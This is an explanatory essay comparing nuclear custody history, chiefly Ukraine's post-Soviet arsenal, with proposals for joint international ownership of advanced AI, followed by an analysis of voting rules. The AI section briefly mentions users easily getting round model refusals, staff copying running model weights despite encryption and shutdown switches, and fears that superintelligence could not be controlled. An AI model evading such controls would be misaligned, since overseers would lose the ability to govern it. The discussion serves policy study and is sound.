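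A Ukrainian general's memoir shows that the three central warhead stores came under Ukrainian command in 1992, and retired Russian officers told Pifer the same. The officers said they had trusted the Ukrainian guards, largely because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces. Budjeryn had written that Moscow kept the stores, but in the exchange among Pifer and colleagues she accepts that she was wrong. Ukraine therefore had physical possession of nuclear warheads for about four years without being able to fire the missiles.

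### The end of the joint command

The joint command needed officers who would serve eleven governments equally, but most of its senior officers were loyal to Moscow. Ukraine's defence minister, Kostyantin Morozov, told the Rada in April 1992 that the command was openly pursuing Russia's interests. Shaposhnikov and his colleagues opposed a separate Ukrainian army because they wanted to keep the old Soviet military space whole. In February, six bombers had flown from a Ukrainian base to Belarus, supposedly for training, and had gone on to Russia for good.

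Russia and Ukraine also quarrelled over the tactical weapons. The Soviet military had begun moving them to Russia in 1991, but Kravchuk suspended the transfers on 23 February 1992, saying that Ukraine could not verify that Russia was destroying the weapons. He was also angry about Russian claims to Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Yeltsin agreed on 11 April to let Ukrainian observers watch the destruction, and the last tactical weapons had left Ukraine by May. According to Budjeryn, the Ukrainian defence ministry had resumed the transfers without the consent of civilian leaders, so Kravchuk may have had little control over the ministry.

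A Russian account in *Russia in Global Affairs* gives a different sequence, in which Ukraine never placed its strategic units in the CIS forces but absorbed them into its own army in April 1992, disrupting the maintenance of the warheads. Yuri Kostenko, a Ukrainian minister who wanted to keep some of the missiles for a time, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Moscow had stopped servicing the weapons to force Ukraine to hand them over. Each side could hurt the other by withholding maintenance, since a Ukrainian factory serviced the large SS-18 missiles in Russia.

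Russia created its own defence ministry in May 1992, leaving Shaposhnikov in command of forces that increasingly belonged to individual states. The CIS abolished the joint command in June 1993, and the Russian defence ministry took over his role in launch decisions. Operational control had stayed in Moscow throughout, so nothing else about it had to change.

Some officers wanted to make the divided arrangement permanent. The Ukrainian general Anatoliy Lopata recalls that in 1994 a Russian deputy defence minister, Boris Gromov, offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine under Russian operational control, while Ukraine would administer them and be able to block launches. This might at last have given Ukraine a technical way to withhold its consent to a launch. But the foreign ministry in Kyiv stopped the plan because a joint force would have required a military alliance with Russia, and avoiding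 one had been a main reason for Ukraine's 1990 promise to become non-nuclear.

### Ownership without control

Ukraine had meanwhile begun to claim ownership of the nuclear weapons on its territory. In December 1992 its foreign ministry told embassies in Kyiv that the four states had inherited "undeniable rights" to become nuclear powers and had chosen to place their weapons under the CIS. Russian officials rejected this, arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised only five nuclear powers and classed every other state as non-nuclear. American officials thought the argument unproductive and avoided it, but they treated the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian and negotiated directly with Kyiv about scrapping them.

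Politicians in Kyiv meant different things by ownership. Kravchuk and his diplomats wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, along with security guarantees. Kostenko wanted to keep the 46 SS-24 missiles, which were built in Ukraine, until they wore out. The Americans accepted that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium, which gave it a fairly solid claim to reactor fuel even though its ownership of the warheads was disputed.

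### Did Ukraine ever have a deterrent?

The arsenal in Ukraine was the world's third largest by number of weapons, but Budjeryn argues in NTI's *Risky Business* that Ukraine gave up "at most, a nuclear option", because it could neither launch the weapons nor replace them.

Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of some of the weapons on its territory run from six to eighteen months. Blair thought the easiest course was to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24s, but these could not hit targets closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out European Russia. The SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they ran on toxic liquid fuel and were due to expire in 1998. Blair considered the bombers' cruise missiles the least well protected and called their coded locks "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

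It is also not certain that all the tactical weapons had locks. Budjeryn believed they did, but Polina Sinovets cites a Russian general in charge of warheads who wrote that Russia did not finish fitting the locks until 1993. Any in Ukraine without locks would probably have been the most usable weapons on its soil, but all the tactical weapons there were gone by May 1992.

Ukraine would have found it harder to maintain a nuclear force than to seize one. It mined uranium but could not enrich it, and it had no warhead factory. In 1993 its space agency estimated that a guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected the existing warheads to expire within five to ten years, after which reprocessing their material would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and its nuclear power stations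 ran on Russian fuel.

The disagreement over whether Ukraine could have used the missiles is partly about dates. In 1992 Ukraine could not fire them. By late 1993 it could perhaps have fired a few, if Russia had allowed it that much time to work on them. Without a new industry, it would have had no reliable missiles by the early 2000s. Kostenko thought that even missiles Ukraine could not launch made the country safer, because they would make an invader cautious. He may have been right for a while, but the missiles also gave Russia a reason to intervene.

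The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because it could not match Russia's conventional forces and nobody would give it a serious security guarantee. Members of the Rada received his article along with a rebuttal by Steven Miller of Harvard, and the next day they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of Miller's. Yet Sinovets and Budjeryn find that almost nobody in Kyiv planned for deterrence. The one prominent exception, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to operate the missiles jointly with Russia and seems to have seen the United States as the enemy.

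### From Lisbon to Budapest

Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their strategic weapons. The last three promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, they also pledged to remove all strategic weapons within seven years of START's entry into force.

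Belarus and Kazakhstan had easier relations with Moscow and caused fewer difficulties than Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, did not ratify START until November 1993, and even then it rejected the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted cuts of only 36 per cent of the country's missiles and 42 per cent of its warheads. Washington and Moscow refused to recognise this as ratification. The United States had already joined the talks after a Russian-Ukrainian summit failed in September, as Pifer describes in *The Trilateral Process*.

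Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for destruction, Russia would compensate Ukraine for their uranium with fuel for its power stations, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. Under the annex, in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), Ukraine would first send at least 200 warheads over ten months, and Russia would provide fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the same period. Neither country had to deliver everything before the other began, an arrangement that Baruch and Gromyko had never offered each other.

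On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum of security assurances. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, and by the end of that year all the former Soviet warheads were in Russia.

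In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the Americans deliberately offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees", so no signatory had to fight for Ukraine, and the memorandum set no penalty for a breach. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia did not attend. After its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning it.

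## Proposals for joint ownership of advanced AI

Since 2023 several writers have proposed that governments share control of the most capable AI models, even though these are harder to keep track of than nuclear warheads. Inspectors could count the warheads that left Ukraine, but an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Before 2023, Zaidi and Dafoe had studied the Baruch Plan with AI in mind.

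These writers are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and with superintelligence, which would far surpass human ability. Engineers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then deploy it, or put it to work. Title to a model means ownership of its weights. Whoever holds the computers that store and run the weights has custody, and authority to use the model covers deployment.

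### A consortium with the sole right to build

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority. A treaty would create one institution and ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member governments would enforce the ban through the cloud-computing companies on their territory. Anyone could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans.

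The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. Its computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate groups under secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences. All members would share the benefits, but few of their citizens would see the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site in a country such as Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China.

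These proposals do not specify a voting rule or who would decide to release a model, much as the consultants of 1946 left the Authority's constitution to others. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computation, promises the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous systems. Without a voting rule, nobody can tell how much oversight a small member would have.

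### A shared laboratory

Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each in its council. CERN does no military work, and its convention requires it to make its results generally available.

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported a €100 billion "CERN for AI", according to a Euractiv report listed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In February 2025 she announced €20 billion for a few very large computing centres and again compared the plan with CERN. The centres are meant to help European companies and researchers catch up, and nobody would have to stop work elsewhere.

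CERN can publish everything because nobody can build a weapon from its results. If a shared AI laboratory published the weights of a dangerous model, any government or criminal group with enough computers could run it. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose concentrating expensive equipment in one place, as CERN does, but without its openness. This also removes the simplest assurance CERN gives its members, that none of them can keep the results from the others.

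### Governments as shareholders

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own satellites that would carry telephone calls and television between continents. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how they based each member's votes on its expected use of the system, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The estimates included long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii, and the country began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

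Later members could together hold at most 17 per cent, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally. Forethought, a research organisation, says the American share could fall no lower than 50.5 per cent. But a starting share of 60.1 per cent, cut by 17 per cent of itself, would fall to 49.9 per cent, so the starting share was probably nearer 61 per cent.

The United States could thus pass any ordinary measure alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members had still not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply without European support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

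The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, its vote could not exceed 40 per cent however much it used the satellites, and an American company, COMSAT, gave up managing the system by 1979. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered the globe by 1969 and was privatised in 2001. Its success is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how joint ownership would work between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed outside and set up its own small system. The members' armed forces also had separate satellites, so nobody's security depended on Intelsat's votes.

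Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a project that would build AGI and then superintelligence. It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban large training runs outside the project, which would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them. The shares would be:

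- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for all countries that keep to the rules;
- 23 per cent for later buyers, including companies, which would have no votes.

The charter would give the United States a majority of the votes, whereas Baruch's plan gave it a hidden veto. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty in the appendix, however, requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the last 23 per cent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Under the appendix rule, it could then deploy a model without any other member's agreement.

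The plan adds physical checks. Engineers would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, so that nobody could read them unless six agreed. Half the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and all nine leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

### A halt without a common owner

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose leaving ownership as it is and policing what the owners do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

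The proposed agreement would put an executive council of the United States and China in charge. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Owners could keep running existing models, but governments would restrict research that might lead to superintelligence. Members would respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, could disrupt the offending project by other means.

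Earlier draft treaties were similar. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about extinction risk, is intended only as an illustration. A halt could also lead to joint development later. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once a globally monitored project existed.

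| Design | Who holds the model | Who holds the computers | Who decides on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Consortium | Consortium, on a neutral country's soil | Not specified |
| Laboratory like CERN | Laboratory, or everyone if it publishes the weights | Laboratory, on the host's soil | Anyone, once the weights are public |
| Forethought's project | Project, with the weights divided among nine founders | Project, with half the computers on American soil | Two-thirds of the votes and, in the main plan, six founders |
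| MIRI's halt | Present owners | Present owners, under inspection | Present owners, for existing models |

### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips play nearly the same role for AI that uranium played in the 1946 plan. Forethought notes that the industry depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for manufacturing steps that no other company can currently take over. Hausenloy and colleagues chose to control computation because chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical and easy to detect.

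MIRI's limit of 16 chips works like the "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because keeping 17 in an unmonitored warehouse would be a violation whatever they were for. At monitored sites, however, inspectors would still have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, which is closer to the kind of inspection the report's consultants distrusted.

The larger the hidden store of chips, the less warning the rule gives. If each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, sixteen would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A thousand, which would cost about $30 million and use little more than a megawatt, would need 23 days. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips for the same 23 days, and a government would struggle to hide a site that used well over 100 megawatts.

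The amount of computation needed to train a model of a given capability is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. A single invention can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, did by delivering about two years of such progress at once. Controls on uranium did not face this problem, because a bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material however well it is designed.

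A bomb has to contain its uranium, but a model needs most of its chips only during training, so a government that stole the finished weights could run them on far fewer chips. The accounting used to detect missing uranium would not detect this theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

Two governments could count each other's chips accurately and still disagree about who was ahead and whether their agreement was keeping the balance between them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that measurements of what models can do are often wrong.

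### Where to draw the line

Most of these plans use the size of the training run to separate dangerous work from safe work, but their limits differ widely. Hausenloy and colleagues and MIRI both set the limit at 10²⁴ operations. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission only above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about four and five times 10²⁴ operations, respectively, so the lower limit would ban training models like these, while the higher one would hardly affect them.

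Any threshold would have to be lowered repeatedly as algorithms improved. The consultants of 1946 also expected to redraw their line, but it separated types of plant that a visitor could recognise. An improved algorithm may be only a few pages of mathematics, so MIRI's plan also restricts research. It would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

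Forethought's plan includes an arrangement similar to the leasing of denatured fuel proposed in 1946. Countries that kept the rules could buy restricted access to a model, sending it questions and receiving answers while it stayed on the project's computers. In one way this is safer than leasing fuel, because the model never leaves the owner's control. But the owner must rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, and Scher and colleagues note that users can still get round such refusals fairly easily. The owner could cut off a customer immediately, whereas the Authority would have had to get its fuel back.

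### Private owners, and what has changed since 2021

In 1946 the United States could offer Oak Ridge and Hanford to an international body because it owned them. Today companies own the leading models and almost all the chips. A government that wanted to share them would first have to buy them, hire their owners or force them to comply. The ban in MAGIC would destroy much of the companies' value. Under Forethought's plan, companies could keep building models under contract and buy shares in the project. The contractor would then have operational control, as the French operator did at Eurodif. If the contractor were American, the United States would have most of the votes, half of the computers and the engineers who understood the models.

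Private ownership was one of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe listed in 2021 between AI and early atomic energy. They also noted that:

- AI research was more open than the bomb project had been;
- AI was already in wide commercial use and cheaper to enter;
- its dangers were harder to picture, and its accidents probably harder to prevent;
- other countries' progress was harder to verify;
- a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once enough of them would survive an attack, but nobody could see a similar plateau for AI.

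AI development has since become more secretive, and so closer to nuclear research in 1946. Leading companies publish much less about how they train their models, and Scher and colleagues found reliable public figures on training computation for only some of them. The dangers are also easier to discuss. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38 per cent saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But nothing has happened with AI that would persuade governments of the danger as Hiroshima did.

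Zaidi and Dafoe also thought the great powers were less locked in rivalry in 2021 than Washington and Moscow had been in 1946. This is now less convincing, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Rendall and colleagues also recount that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

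AI capabilities show no sign yet of levelling off. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat both. If a small lead in AI might be decisive, joint owners have less reason to accept equal shares and more reason to suspect one another.

### The case against a single project

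A body with the sole right to build the most powerful AI would itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own proposed agreement, which would centralise chips and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Forethought adds that each government in a coalition would insist on checks because it feared the others. That is plausible during negotiations, but once the project had a working model, the checks would hold only if the other members could stop the strongest from using it alone.

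Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that separate research groups would probably find ways to make AI safe faster than one institution. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would reduce security somewhat.

The host could also seize the project. A neutral country such as Singapore would have little use for the computers without the staff, but it could not defend them against a great power. Forethought proposes the divided weights and shut-down switches mainly to guard against the United States. These would be physical checks of the kind that Ukraine's president wanted and never got. But the encryption protects a model only in storage. To run the model, the computers have to reassemble the weights in memory, and half of those computers would be in the United States. Unless the hardware hid the weights from its own operators, American staff could copy a model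 while it was running, and switches in London or Tokyo could not disable the copy. If any founder could use the switches alone, it might also shut the project down over a trade dispute.

Rivals might cheat or refuse to join. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes Washington would not accept that. It would offer outsiders profits, access to models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, and would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that broke the rules. A Chinese leader could reasonably object that he was being asked to stop training while an American majority decided when to deploy. China might well build its own system, secretly or openly, and the allied project would then be one side in a race.

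Refusing all agreements does not stop rivals from developing advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with the other side ahead, with a war, or with nobody in control of the winning system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They want both countries to join an agreement from the start, but admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a secret project elsewhere and abandoning the agreement.

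MIRI has a more basic objection to building superintelligence jointly. It thinks nobody knows how to make such a system do what its owners want, and that dividing the shares among nine governments would not help. By contrast, the Authority proposed in 1946 would have known how to run a reactor. Forethought's plan might also bring the danger sooner, because it calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts this acceleration in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project slow down later. The plan depends on the project actually slowing down, and its members would lose money and perhaps their lead if it did.

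### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government has offered to put its leading models under joint ownership. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies keep their models and the right to deploy them, and foreign governments have no part in the accord.

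A few days earlier, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

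On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the channel for this was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted. Like the missile warning centre once planned for Moscow, the channel would let each side choose what to report.

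Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Both versions concern how each government uses its own systems, and neither report mentions any way to check compliance.

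At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, a treaty that relied on TSMC and ASML to track new chips would also need China's factories to report theirs.

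## How joint owners decide: veto, majority or automatic trigger

Several plans for joint control of AI do not specify a voting rule, just as the American consultants did not specify one for atomic energy in 1946. Joint owners make at least five kinds of decision, and a rule that suits one can be a poor choice for another because mistakes have different consequences in each.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong yes | Cost of a wrong no |
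|---|---|---|
| Use the capability | Damage to the innocent, perhaps a war | An attack goes unanswered |
| Inspect a member | Some expense and exposed secrets | A hidden programme continues |
| Punish a member | An innocent member suffers and may leave | Cheating becomes cheap |
| Admit a newcomer | A hostile or careless partner gets access | The excluded country builds its own |
| Let a member leave | It takes away knowledge and perhaps equipment | An unwilling member stops cooperating |

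In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of voting rule as a general problem. The more votes a decision needs, the less often members suffer from decisions they opposed, but the more time and bargaining each decision takes. They concluded that a group should choose the threshold that minimizes this harm and effort combined, and that the threshold will differ between types of decision.

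The United Nations Charter combines majority votes with vetoes. According to the United Nations' *The Security Council*, a yearbook chapter on 1946 and 1947, a new member needs the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member can veto, and then a decision of the General Assembly. An amendment needs two-thirds of the Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all members, including the permanent five, so no permanent member can lose its veto without its consent. By mid-1947 the Council had received eleven applications for membership and recommended four. The Soviet Union and the Western powers kept blocking each other's candidates until 1955, when they let in sixteen countries at once. The veto over admission had given each side something to trade, regardless of the applicants' merits.

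Voting of any kind works badly for withdrawal, since no vote can make a government cooperate. Partners can only agree in advance on what a departing member owes and what it leaves behind. Urenco's owners did this by keeping the secrecy and inspection rules in force after a departure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. The other parties have never agreed on whether it left.

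### Five owners and one vote

Suppose that five countries own a weapon or a defence together. Each votes independently on whether to use it, with a 0.8 probability of voting yes when use is warranted and 0.1 when it is not. If the vote must be unanimous, they have a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of approving a warranted use and a 0.001 per cent chance (0.1⁵) of approving an unwarranted one. The table gives the results for every voting threshold, and for cases in which one of the five always votes no or always votes yes.

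| Yes votes needed | Warranted use goes ahead | Unwarranted use goes ahead | Warranted use, if one owner always refuses | Unwarranted use, if one owner always pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 97% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.86% | 82% | 5.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.046% | 41% | 0.37% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 0% | 0.01% |

A simple majority looks attractive here. It acts in 94 per cent of real emergencies, more often than any single owner would, and still makes fewer mistakes than any of them. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the underlying result in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability increases with the number of voters. Majority voting also copes better with a stubborn member, who can prevent every use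 under unanimity.

Whether unanimity is too strict depends on how often false alarms occur and how the harm of a wrongful use compares with the harm of failing to act. Moving from unanimity to three of five raises the chance of acting in a real emergency by 61 percentage points, about 72 times the 0.855-point rise in the chance of acting in each false alarm. With 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency, a majority rule is better only if a wrongful use does less than about 7 per cent of the harm of failing to act in a real emergency. Missile interceptors easily meet that condition, because wasting one does far less harm than losing a city. A wrongful nuclear launch would do too much harm to meet it, so the Multilateral Force's planners had a reason to insist on unanimity besides the wish to keep an American veto.

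#### When the owners are not independent

These figures assume that the owners get their information independently. Suppose instead that all five watch the same radar. In one false alarm out of twenty, it shows a convincing attack, and each owner then votes yes with probability 0.8. In the other nineteen, each votes yes about 6 per cent of the time. Any one owner is still wrong in a tenth of all false alarms, but the owners' errors now tend to coincide. Unanimity permits unwarranted use in 1.6 per cent of false alarms, about 1,600 times the earlier figure, and a three-of-five majority permits it in 4.9 per cent. If the owners always voted alike, every rule in the table would give the same result as a single owner, 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

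Alliances have a similar effect. If three of the five owners always vote together, they decide alone under majority rule, and unwarranted use goes ahead 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.86 per cent. Under unanimity the other two must also agree, which lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent. This is roughly why the Soviet Union, with two reliable votes out of eleven in 1946, held on to its veto.

Unanimity may also be less safe than it looks. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in a 1998 paper that a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who realizes this may treat their presumed agreement as evidence and vote to convict despite private doubts. An owner with doubts about a warning could reason the same way. But governments that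 talk before they vote would probably reason differently, and talking also brings out what each of them knows.

### Votes of different sizes

Countries that pay more usually want more votes. Weighted voting gives them more, but a member's number of votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three owners have 49, 49 and 2 votes and decisions need 51. Any two can pass a motion and none can alone, so the owner with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a member's power by counting the combinations of members in which its vote turns defeat into victory.

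A country can have a vote that never affects the result. When Euratom's six founders voted in their Council of ministers on a proposal from the Commission, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Twelve of the 17 votes were enough to pass the proposal. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

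A voting threshold can also give one member an unstated veto. The most important decisions in the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them by itself. It could also block decisions by itself in Intelsat's early years.

Governments have accepted weighted votes mainly on money and administration, and the Multilateral Force's planners did not let the decision to fire be made that way. A country can usually recover what it loses in a budget vote in the next bargain, but it might not survive losing a vote about a launch.

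### A United Nations force that kept the veto

Article 43 of the UN Charter commits every member to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements. In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, to study how this would work. No member has signed such an agreement.

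*The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) reports that all the major powers rejected an international force outside the veto. The Military Staff Committee's report of April 1947, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 43*, said that only the Security Council could decide to use the force, and that until it did, each contingent would stay under its own government's exclusive command. Even when serving the Council, a contingent would keep its national commander, who could communicate directly with his own authorities on all matters. The five governments would thus have kept custody of their forces and most operational control, and each could have blocked any use.

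The permanent members disagreed over nearly everything else that might have given one of them an advantage. The Soviet Union wanted each to contribute forces equal in strength and composition, while the other four proposed "comparable" contributions that could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces. Equality would have limited the whole UN force to what the weakest contributor could supply. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had an aircraft carrier, so under the Soviet proposal no member could have contributed one unless the Council made an exception. Gromyko objected that comparable contributions would give some powers an obvious advantage over others.

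Estimates of the force's size also differed widely. According to Geib, the Soviet Union's estimate was 125,000 men, 600 bombers and 300 fighters, while the United States' was 300,000 men, 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters. Britain, France and China, like the Soviet Union, favoured a small force. All five had submitted provisional estimates by the end of July 1947, and the committee then set up a sub-committee to reconcile them, according to the UN Military Staff Committee's *Letter Dated 2 July 1948* (1948). The Security Council had already stopped discussing the report on 15 July 1947, after failing to agree on contributions. The committee's talks ended in August 1948.

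The Soviet Union could have stopped the UN force with one vote, but a veto only blocks decisions, and some Soviet worries did not depend on a decision. American aircraft stationed at a foreign base for the UN would still have been American. Gromyko argued that providing bases "inevitably affects the sovereignty of states", and the Soviet delegation wanted each country's contingent kept on its own territory.

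The dispute over withdrawal shows that whom a veto helps depends on what happens if the Council decides nothing. Both texts kept the veto. Under the text that the other four permanent members supported, troops who had finished a task would leave "as soon as possible", at a time fixed by the Council, so one permanent member could have kept them in place by vetoing every proposed date. The Soviet text required them to leave within thirty to ninety days unless the Council decided otherwise, so one permanent member could have sent them home by vetoing an extension.

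Washington also doubted how useful the force would be. In 1946 Britain suggested that members promise to make all their national forces available to the Council if asked. The State Department's *British Proposal To Make the Whole of a Nation's Forces Available* (1946) advised against it. American law required Congress to approve a specific number of troops, and leading senators wanted the number small. The paper also called armed action by the Council "highly improbable" under the unanimity rule, and action against a permanent member practically impossible. That left only action against small nations, which did not require large forces. The American estimate a year later was nonetheless the largest on record from the talks, perhaps because the armed services were thinking more about speed and reach than about which cases could get past a veto.

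The veto therefore made the force acceptable in principle but removed most of the reason to build it. Each government had to accept risks, such as foreign bases and a rival's troops in a third country, for a force that could never act in the conflicts it feared most. The worsening relations of 1947 and 1948 might have ended the talks under any rule, but the force already offered too little in return for these risks in 1946, when the State Department wrote its paper.

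The Soviet Union also objected to a much smaller force. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the UN secretary-general, suggested a guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men to protect UN missions and supervise votes. The Soviet delegate Yakov Malik called it an illegal way to bypass the Security Council. The Council was able to call for military help for South Korea in June 1950 because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

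### Inspections that go ahead unless stopped

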